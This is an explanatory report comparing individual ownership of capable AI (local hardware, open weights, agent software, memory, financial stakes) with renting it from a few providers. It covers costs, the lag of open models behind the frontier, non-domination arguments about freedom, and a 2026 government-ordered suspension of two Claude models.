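# Owning AI or renting it: broad individual ownership of capable AI compared with services from a few providers

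## What it means to own an AI

Most people use artificial intelligence (AI) as a service that runs on a company's computers, at a price and under rules the company sets. People could instead own the AI themselves, as they own a car or a laptop, or own part of the companies and machines that produce it. Economists, technologists and political philosophers disagree about which arrangement would suit a society with very capable AI, and their disagreements concern income, privacy, political power and safety. The question is difficult partly because "own" can refer to at least five different things, and an argument for owning one of them is not necessarily an argument for owning the others.

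### The basic terms

The AI systems discussed here are built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. Its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, determine how each part of the input affects the response. Training sets the weights. Computers run the model on huge amounts of text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both require compute, the field's word for chips and machine time. Training costs a great deal before anyone can use the model, and each use then adds a small cost for inference.

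Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. The weights are a file, which can be very large. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights for the Chinese company's model, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, subject to the licence. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning that their makers don't release the weights. There are also degrees of openness, because a developer can publish or withhold the training data, the code and the weights separately, as the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* explains. Willison credits Moonshot AI with writing "open weight" and never "open source", since its licence puts conditions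 on large commercial users.

A provider is a company or public body that runs models on its own computers for others to use. Rented access means using a model on those computers, on terms the provider sets and can change. Most frontier models (the most capable at a given date) are available only through rented access, and open-weight models are usually some months behind them.

An agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for example by buying, negotiating or writing software, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The program sends the model a request with some background, and the model returns a proposed step, such as opening a web page. The program carries out the step, sends back the result and requests the next one. Because the program and the model are separate, they can have different owners and run on different machines.

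### Five things a person might own

Hardware is the most familiar kind of property involved in owning an AI. A phone, laptop or graphics card belongs to whoever bought it, and while one person's job occupies the chip, no one else can use it.

Millions of people can hold the same weights at once, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and takes nothing away from the original. Anyone who downloads the weights gets a copy and a licence that sets out what they may do with it. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository gives everyone free permission to run the model, modify it, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and sell copies. Firms that sell access to the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once their group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, and very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies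 to purely internal use. The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot AI withdraw the permission later.

The agent software is the program that takes the actions. *nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared nine personal agents on the market in the autumn of 2026 by where the program runs and whether its code is open. All four closed products, from Meta, OpenAI, Manus and a start-up named Today, ran on a computer in the vendor's cloud, while all five open ones ran on the user's own device or server. Liu, Liu and Zhang build one of the five open agents, so they have a stake in the contrast, but anyone can check the facts behind it. Their agent also shows the limits of owning only the software. It comes without a model, so the user picks one and usually pays a provider for it. An agent on the user's own phone may therefore still depend on rented access for every decision it makes.

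Agents also build up a memory of the person they work for. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on the security of such records, lists their contents as long-term memories, the user's settings and a history of the tools the agent has used. OpenClaw, an open agent, keeps these in files and loads them into the text the model reads before it responds. The model's weights don't change, so a person could move the same memory to a different model, provided that whoever stores the files allows it.

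Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, treat this memory as an economic asset separate from the weights. Their mathematical model, tested only on simulated data, assumes that copying a memory is free but keeping it accurate takes continuing effort from both the person who corrects it and the platform that engineers it. Because the two split the income, at least one of them gets less than the full return on its effort. If an hour of corrections adds $10 to what a memory earns and the person's share is half, the person gains only $5 from that hour. Giving one party all the income restores its incentive but removes the other's, and Chen and colleagues conclude that dividing the rights works better than ownership by the user alone or the platform alone. The result depends on the memory earning money from outside buyers, so someone whose files serve only their own agent has much less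 reason to share the rights to them.

The last of the five is a financial claim, which gives its holder a right to part of the income from AI but no AI to use. It may be a share in a company that makes models or chips, a stake in a fund that holds such shares, or a dividend that a government pays from such a fund.

### The rights that make up ownership

Lawyers and philosophers long ago stopped treating ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing. In the account that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* gives of the subject, one influential school, bundle theory, holds that property is just whatever collection of entitlements the law grants in a given case, like sticks in a bundle that several people can divide among themselves. Its rival starts from the ordinary case, in which one person holds nearly all the sticks. Both sides make use of a list that the legal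 scholar A. M. Honoré drew up in 1961, of eleven "standard incidents" of ownership. For AI, six rights do most of the work, and each has a counterpart in Honoré's list:

- to use the AI for purposes of one's own choosing (Honoré's right to use);
- to change it, by training it further, rewriting its instructions or swapping out a part (his right to manage, and his right to the capital, which extends to consuming or destroying the thing);
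- to exclude others, its maker included, from using it or looking into it (his right to possess);
- to sell it or give it away (transmissibility);
- to draw income from it (the right to the income);
- not to be cut off from it (the right to security, which is immunity from having the thing taken away, together with the absence of any end date).

Honoré's list also includes a duty not to use one's property harmfully. Later theorists mostly accept this duty but treat it as something everyone owes to everyone, whether or not they own anything, rather than as part of property. On either view, people still own their AI if the law forbids using it to hurt others, just as they still own their cars if the law sets a speed limit.

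People can also have a right on paper without being able to exercise it, and this happens more often with software than with umbrellas, one of Honoré's examples. A provider can switch off an account in seconds, whatever the contract promised, and the customer can seek a remedy only afterwards. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) caps the company's liability at $100 or the last twelve months' payments, whichever is greater. So the right not to be cut off is worth most to someone who also has the AI in their possession.

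### Six hard cases

The table applies the six rights to arrangements that people loosely call "having" an AI. The "same model" in the third row is Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google that cloud companies host and people can also run on home machines.

| Arrangement | Use | Change | Exclude others | Sell | Draw income | Not be cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Within the provider's rules | Settings only | Other users, but not the provider | No | From the output only | No |
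| Open-weight model on a cloud host | Within the host's rules | Yes, where the host will run an altered copy | Other users, but rarely the host | Copies of the weights, but not the hosted service | From the output and from products built on it | Not by this host, but others offer the same model |
| The same model on a home computer | Yes | Yes | From the machine and its files, but not from the model | Yes, machine and copies | Yes | Yes, while the hardware lasts |
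| A share in an AI company | No | No; a vote at most | No | Yes, the share | Yes | From the share, yes; it carries no access to AI |
| Monthly compute allowance | Up to the allowance | If the holder may load a model of their own choice | From the allowance only | If the scheme permits resale | Through resale, or through work done with it | Depends on whoever issues it |
| Free "personal" agent on a platform | Within the platform's rules | Name, memory and permissions, but not the model | Other users, but not yet the platform | No | Only what the agent earns or saves the user | No |

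Subscribers to an AI service may own what it produces, but they do not own the service. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both assign users whatever rights the companies have in the output. OpenAI forbids users to modify, copy, lease or sell its service, or to transfer their rights under the contract, though it may transfer its own to a successor. It may suspend an account for a breach of its rules, a legal requirement, or a use that could harm anyone, and it may discontinue the service with notice and a refund of unused prepayments. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) reserve a broader right to change, suspend or end the service or a person's access "at any time without notice", though the company commits to try to give reasonable warning before it stops offering a service. Users can appeal a suspension at either company, which reviews the appeal itself.

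A cloud host that runs an open-weight model has its own terms and can also close a customer's account, but the customer can then buy access to the same model from another host. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 at its release, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (a token is a word or a piece of one). This protection comes from competition rather than a property right, and Moonshot AI keeps some control over it because its licence requires the larger hosts to reach an agreement with the company first.

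In the home-computer row, nearly every answer is yes. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement promises "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models", which is nearly true of the copy on the machine. The Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use, and the larger versions run offline on consumer graphics cards once someone has compressed the weights. However, the owner has no claim to the next version and cannot stop anyone else from running the same one. An agent also has to deal with other people's systems, so Blockchain Commons, an organisation that works on digital identity, overstates the case when it describes a local model, combined with credentials the user holds, as a setup in which nothing about one's digital life requires a third party's permission. The restaurant-booking service Resy, for example, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who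 use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Kimi K3 would get the same answers on paper, but a household would need a data-centre server to run it.

The free "personal" agent fits the ordinary idea of ownership worst, because so much about it looks like possession. Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Users give it a name and a face, decide which accounts it may access, can read a log of everything it did and can tell it to forget things. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a larger computer, that no other user's agent can reach. That machine is in Meta's cloud, and Meta owns the model. By default Meta may use what people ask, though they can opt out. The company has promised a version,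 due later in 2026, that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta cannot look inside. The key would change only one entry in the table, the right to exclude, and the user would still depend on Meta to keep the machine running.

### Control and income

Operational control is the power to decide what an AI does, to change it, and to keep it running without another party's consent. It combines the rights in the table to use, to change and not to be cut off. A financial claim is the right to income and, usually, the right to sell the claim itself.

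Operational control of an AI and a share of its profits can be held separately. Someone who runs Gemma 4 on a desktop controls the model but receives none of Google's profits. Someone who holds non-voting shares in an AI company has a stake in its profits but no control over its models. With voting shares, a small shareholder can help choose directors, but the vote does not let them run, alter or keep any particular model. A subscriber to an AI service has neither control nor a share of the profits. A person who sells services done by a model on their own hardware has control and earns an income from it, though the income may be small because any competitor can download the same model if its weights are open.

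Much of the debate about sharing the wealth from AI depends on this distinction. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho of the institute Epoch AI consider a world in which machines do most of the work (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and rank proposals by how much control of capital they give citizens. Cash payments give the least. A state investment fund gives somewhat more, because the state can act as a shareholder as well as a legislator. Universal basic capital, a policy that gives every citizen income-earning assets, gives more again. But they add that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate small shareholdings would. Control over firms, however strong, would not give anyone an agent of their own, and a household with an excellent agent could still be poor. Chen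 and colleagues reach a parallel result in the narrower setting of an agent's memory, where rights of control and rights to income affect different decisions and cannot substitute for one another.

### From mainframe to cloud

Computing has moved from renting to owning before, and then partway back. In the 1950s and 1960s computers were so expensive that organisations typically leased them, most often from IBM, which offered its machines only on lease until a 1956 settlement with the US government obliged it to sell them as well. Individuals who wanted to use a computer bought time on a distant one through a terminal. From 1977, mass-market personal computers put the hardware in homes, and a program on a disk kept working whatever happened to its publisher. From the 2000s, much of the work moved off owners' machines into data centres that a few companies run. Adobe's design software shows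 how this affected the sixth right. In 2013 Adobe stopped developing the boxed version and offered new versions only by subscription. People who had the boxed version could keep using it, but subscribers who stopped paying lost the program.

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* appeals to this history, presenting widely available AI as the next step after the supercomputing power that people now have on their desks and in their pockets. The history only partly supports that reading. Households own powerful machines, mainly because chips became cheap. But they now rent much of what runs on those machines, or get it free on a company's terms, even though the devices could do much of the work themselves.

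### Two futures and the ground between them

This report compares two ways of arranging a society with very capable AI. In one, households have operational control of their own agents, models or hardware, or they own capital that earns income from AI. In the other, they rent access from a few companies or receive it from the state. People could use AI widely under either arrangement. Meta's essay argues against concentrating AI in a few institutions and proposes free versions for billions of people, with an auction for those who want more compute. Those people would still have rented access on Meta's machines.

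Few proposals call for pure ownership or pure renting. Alex Komoroske, a software founder writing in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, concedes that a handful of companies may have to build the models because they are so expensive. Komoroske sees the danger in bundling those models with people's memories, and argues that people should share the computing but keep the memory private and portable. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar split for agents that accompany a person over years. Perception and memory stay on the person's own devices, while harder reasoning may go to a cloud model. The system shows what leaves the device and sends only summaries fit for the purpose. In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, the writer Anil Dash (2026) places ownership with communities, which would build small tools for their own needs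 and stay responsible for them over time. Under universal basic compute, each person would hold an allowance of computing power to use, sell or donate, on machines they do not run. A citizen might also rent all their AI from a provider while owning a share of that provider's profits through a public fund.

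## What a household can run on its own hardware

Anyone who wants operational control over an AI needs a machine that can run it. Whether a machine can run a given model depends mostly on how much memory it has. That is why a gaming PC can run the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, while Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server.

### The memory arithmetic

To write each token, a processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory and combine them with the text so far, so its speed depends on how fast the weights arrive. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory next to its processor. A PC's main memory is usually larger but many times slower, and its disk is slower still. A model that fits entirely in the card's memory can write faster than most people read, but if part of it sits on disk, the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights.

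The memory that the weights take up is:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes

A model's weights are usually called parameters when people count them. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes) during training and round it to 8 or 4 bits (one byte or half a byte) for use, which is called quantisation. Rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot AI applied quantisation during the later stages of Kimi K3's training so that the model would work well at 4 bits.

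At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 44 gaming cards of 32 gigabytes each. Two other large open-weight models came out in the autumn of 2026. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December.

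| Model | Parameters | Used for each token | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB | 16 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Real files are somewhat larger than the simple formula predicts, because 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the rounded numbers and developers tend to keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would fill 49 cards. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists Ergo at 626 gigabytes in 4 bits, 1.17 terabytes in 8 and 2.22 terabytes in 16. For Ergo, the formula is therefore nearly exact at higher precision and about 12% low at 4 bits.

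The card has to hold working memory as well as the weights. The model stores a set of numbers for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. In an August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights, about 7 gigabytes of working memory for an 8,000-token conversation, and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. On those assumptions, a 31-billion-parameter model takes about 26 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits on a 32-gigabyte card has about 40 billion parameters.

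Long tasks use up that room quickly. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens for one reply, and Epoch AI estimates that the working memory then grows to about 16 gigabytes. The same 31-billion-parameter model would need about 35 gigabytes in total and would no longer fit on the card. Developers can shrink the working memory, with some loss of quality or speed. But an agent that reads web pages, files and its own notes uses far more working memory than a chatbot, so a model that fits on a card for chat may be too big for an agent.

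### Ways round the limit

Hobbyists have found three ways to run models that are too big for one card, and each has a price.

They can round the weights further. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* lists versions of Kimi K3 rounded to between one and two bits per weight, ranging from 594 to 861 gigabytes. The smallest would still fill 19 gaming cards, and rounding this far preserves much less of the original.

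Households can also leave most of the model on disk. The three large models in the table use a design called mixture of experts, which splits most of the weights into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 blocks and uses 16 at a time, so under 4% of its parameters take part in any one step. The next token may need different blocks, so the machine must have access to all of them. In March 2026 Willison described experiments in which enthusiasts streamed the blocks from disk as needed. One reported running Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, a speed at which a 20,000-token reply takes more than nine hours. Kimi K3 uses more data per token, about 58 gigabytes of active weights. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need around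 eight seconds to load them, or less if some were already in memory.

Finally, they can link several computers. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes four networked desktop Macs with two terabytes of combined memory, running a version of Kimi K3 compressed to 817 gigabytes. A setup like that costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a rich enthusiast or a small firm could afford.

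For a supported Kimi K3 setup, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight of AMD's equivalent. Hyperstack, which rents out such chips, got the model working on 32 older ones at $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day.

A household can run models on its own hardware, but it cannot train a large one. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Even at the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged for its older chips, two months would cost about $11.5 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. A household can fine-tune a small model at home, but it starts from weights that someone else paid to produce.

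### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI has measured how much a household gives up by using a model it can download, and how much more it gives up by using one that fits on a single graphics card.

Epoch AI estimated how far downloadable models of any size lag behind the best closed models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and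 GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had put the lag at three months.

Epoch AI's August 2025 study estimated how far open models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. It limited the open models to 28 billion parameters in the years of the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, fitted a trend line to the best models in each group, and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning; 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis; and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Epoch AI warned that the lag in ordinary use may be longer, because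 developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The study also looked only at models that fit entirely on the card, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage.

Scores from 2026 roughly agree with that range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, and the two scores' margins of error overlap widely. The best closed model of February 2026 scored 156.6, so a household running a 35-billion-parameter model was further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models were.

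Later measurements of open-weight models in narrower fields give longer lags than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture (September 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models.

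There is reasonable evidence that the lag of open models behind closed ones is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with every era. In the latest era, which began with AI agents in late 2025, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks just weeks after Fable's release. The researchers still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because developers can inflate a model's scores by training it on exercises that closely resemble a public test.

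### Harder tasks and unreleased models

Amazon's figures for Ergo show how much the choice of test matters. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and on two private sets of tasks. One set is software work from Amazon's own businesses, which it kept out of training, and the other is very long tasks.

| Model | Public DeepSWE | Private software tasks | Very long tasks |
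|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed, current) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, current) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |

Scores are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt. On the public test, the two best open models beat the closed ones. On the private software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 led Ergo by 20 points, and on very long tasks it solved about three times as many. Amazon's interest in Ergo looking good is a reason to be careful about Ergo's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own tasks, but it can't explain why Ergo lost so clearly to its competitors. Mistral also published a result against its own interest, in which graders comparing code blind preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large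 4 on 78% of prompts.

Measured in months, Ergo isn't far behind. It beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from seven months earlier, on all three tests. But in those months OpenAI went from solving 7% of the very long tasks to solving 45%. When the best models improve faster, the gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. Similarly, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model then had 60 points.

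Unreleased models add to the gap. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so its four-month estimate leaves out whatever a lab keeps for internal use. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Claude Mythos Preview since February 2026 when a selected group got access in April. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the public frontier on Epoch AI's index, but projected that Moonshot AI would need about 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview. That projection extends a trend line from a handful of models and uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues point out that delays before release are not new. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, whereas they put the delay between Mythos and the public release of Fable at about 114 days. Delays of that length have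 probably inflated open models' apparent progress less than critics suggest, but they still give a lab's staff better AI than any household can buy or download.

The gap matters much less for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, tested more than twenty local models on a million real queries from chat and reasoning tasks. The share of queries that local models could answer accurately rose from 23% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. The study covered only single questions with single answers. An agent that books a trip or contests a bill has to get many steps right in a row, and the scores on Amazon's long tasks suggest that small and open models do worst on this kind of work.

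### Why a data centre runs the same model more cheaply

Even if a household accepts a weaker model, data centres have two large cost advantages. The first is batching. A chip must read all the active weights from memory to write one token for one person, but it can use the same read to write one token each for fifty people, with a separate set of calculations for each. A home card serving one person leaves most of its calculating power idle while it waits for memory. The second advantage applies to very large models, whose blocks of weights have to be spread over many chips with fast links between them. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more chips for Kimi K3 for this reason.

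The second advantage is that a data centre's chips are rarely idle. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in August 2025. Over three years, or 26,280 hours, an owner who uses the card 5% of the time, a little over an hour a day, gets 1,314 hours of use at $1.90 an hour. At 60%, the card runs for 15,768 hours at $0.16 an hour. Card prices change, and every extra $500 adds 38 cents an hour at 5% use and 3 cents at 60%. Electricity adds about 10 cents an hour for a card that draws 575 watts, at 18 cents a kilowatt-hour.

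If the card writes 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 an hour. Amazon charges $3 per million tokens written by Ergo, so the same output would cost 54 cents there. After electricity, the owner saves about 44 cents an hour, and the card pays for itself only if it runs for more than five hours a day for three years. This comparison favors the card, because Ergo is a much stronger model than any the card can hold. But it also leaves out Amazon's charge of $1 per million tokens read, which is heavily discounted for repeated text, and agents read far more than they write. A household whose agents work through the night could break even fairly easily, but one that asks a few questions a day never would.

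Most households would compare the card with a flat subscription. Over three years, the $20-a-month plans common in 2026 cost $720, less than a third of the price of the card, and a $100-a-month plan costs $3,600. Small models that run on a laptop or phone the household already owns need no new hardware and cost only the electricity.

Large models are harder to justify at home. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, puts an eight-chip server able to run Ergo at $400,000 to $500,000. At the midpoint, with the server in use 5% of the time over three years, that is about $340 per hour of use. Gupta also cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice Amazon's hosted price. Some buyers pay extra anyway to keep their data on machines they control. In a survey Gupta cites, 42% of businesses used open-weight models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive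 work, though many presumably ran them on someone else's cloud. *Intelligence per Watt* found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models.

### Owning alone, owning jointly

In December 2026, a household with a good gaming PC can own and run a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, together with its agent software and memory. The model will write, summarise, translate and answer most ordinary questions about as well as the best rented models did perhaps a year earlier, and nobody else can switch it off. It will do much worse at long, complicated jobs. The household pays more per answer than a subscriber would, unless it uses the machine heavily or already had it.

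A group of households could plausibly buy the hardware to run a model on the scale of Ergo or Kimi K3. Three hundred households could buy a $450,000 server for $1,500 each, plus power, cooling and the wages of someone to run it. They would keep it far busier than any of them could alone, because they would use it at different times and the server could batch their requests. Members would share control of the server and would have to agree on which model to run and who may use it when it is full. The group still could not run closed frontier models.

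Epoch AI found that models that run on a single graphics card gained 125 points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models gained 80. If the lag between them stays under a year, the same card will run something close to today's best models by late 2027, at least by benchmark scores. Whether that is enough depends on the job. Writing a letter to a landlord takes a fixed level of skill, but in a negotiation it also matters how good the other side's agent is.

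Consumer graphics cards are gaining capacity more slowly than flagship models are growing. The RTX 5090 has 8 gigabytes more memory than the RTX 4090, which raised Epoch AI's estimate of the largest model a card can run from 28 to 40 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's flagship grew from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in the first seven months of 2026. Longer reasoning also uses more memory, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models' outputs were growing about fivefold in length each year. Better methods for streaming models from disk would help most with jobs that can run overnight.

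Rented access may also become scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, which its researchers treat as a sign of a coming shortage. Providers would then have to raise prices or ration use, and a graphics card at home would look like a better purchase. But the card's price could rise too, because gaming cards and data-centre chips compete for some of the same factory capacity.

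What a household can run depends most of all on companies continuing to publish model weights. Amazon and Mistral publish theirs partly to win customers who want control. Mistral spent about three weeks testing Large 4 with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing its weights. A company can stop releasing new models at any time, for commercial reasons or because it or a government judges the risk of misuse too high. Households would keep the copies they already had, but those would fall further behind newer models each month.

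## Autonomy and the power to cut off access

A household that runs its own AI usually gets a weaker model than a subscriber does, and often pays more per answer. The main reason to accept both is that nobody else can take the AI away. Behind that reason is an argument about freedom, which has four premises:

1. People come to think and act through AI.
2. A provider, or a government giving orders to a provider, can change that AI or withdraw it at will.
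3. Being subject to such a power makes a person less free, even if nobody ever uses it.
4. People who own their AI escape that power, or most of it.

The fourth premise often goes unstated, but without it the argument gives no reason to prefer owning.

The first premise is truer of some people than of others. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would lose almost nothing if it disappeared, but someone whose agent answers letters, tracks bills and keeps a record of disputes with the landlord would lose a good deal. Such dependence isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. A programmer who forgets how to write certain code by hand, but builds more with an assistant, may be better off. The second premise then matters more, though, because the programmer can no longer fall back on working alone.

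### Freedom as non-domination

The third premise comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition unrelated to the American party. On the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, a condition called non-domination.

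The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the difference with the example of a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. On the non-interference view, this slave has a good deal of freedom, and he becomes freer as he learns how to stay on his master's good side. Many people find that absurd. The slave is better off than one with a cruel master, but his own master may still whip him tomorrow. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley similarly argued that, although England governed the American colonies lightly, the power that let it take one penny from the colonists would also let it take their last.

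*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the three conditions for domination in Pettit's 1996 essay "Freedom as Antipower" to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton's main examples are advertising and social media. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on another device don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he already adjusts his behaviour to a system he has no say in. A subscriber to an AI service might likewise avoid a medical or political question in case it gets the account flagged.

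Providers easily meet the first condition and mostly meet the second. Their contracts reserve the right to suspend customers and limit what customers can recover, although a provider that annoys enough people will lose business. Whether they meet the third depends on how much people do through AI, and so does whether withdrawing a service counts as interference at all. Pettit defines interference as a more or less deliberate worsening of someone's choices, measured against a baseline that depends on context. A pharmacist who stops stocking a shampoo has not made anyone less free, but one who refuses to hand over insulin arguably has. Most uses of AI in 2026 are closer to the shampoo, but the argument gets stronger as people come to need AI for work, official business and medical advice.

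"Arbitrary" also has a technical meaning here. On one reading, a power is arbitrary unless rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it, and on the other, unless the people subject to it control it. Pettit illustrates the second reading with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice. Bob can refuse her the keys tonight, but he would be following her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. People who ask a provider to block gambling sites after midnight are in Andrea's position, unlike people whose requests a provider blocks under a policy they had no part in.

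Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is only a more obscure name for secure non-interference. If they are right, the case against renting depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do, and a well-run provider may well do better than an old home computer. Pettit replies that a person with a kind master is still dominated, even if the master is unlikely to interfere. According to *Republicanism*, the remedy is to curb the master's power or to reduce the other person's dependence on him. For rented AI, legal rights would curb the provider's power, and competition or ownership would reduce the user's dependence.

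### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The power to cut off access was hypothetical until June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic employees. It gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models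 off for all customers, including Americans.

That evening Willison (2026) ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Buying access through another company didn't help. The British broadcaster LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

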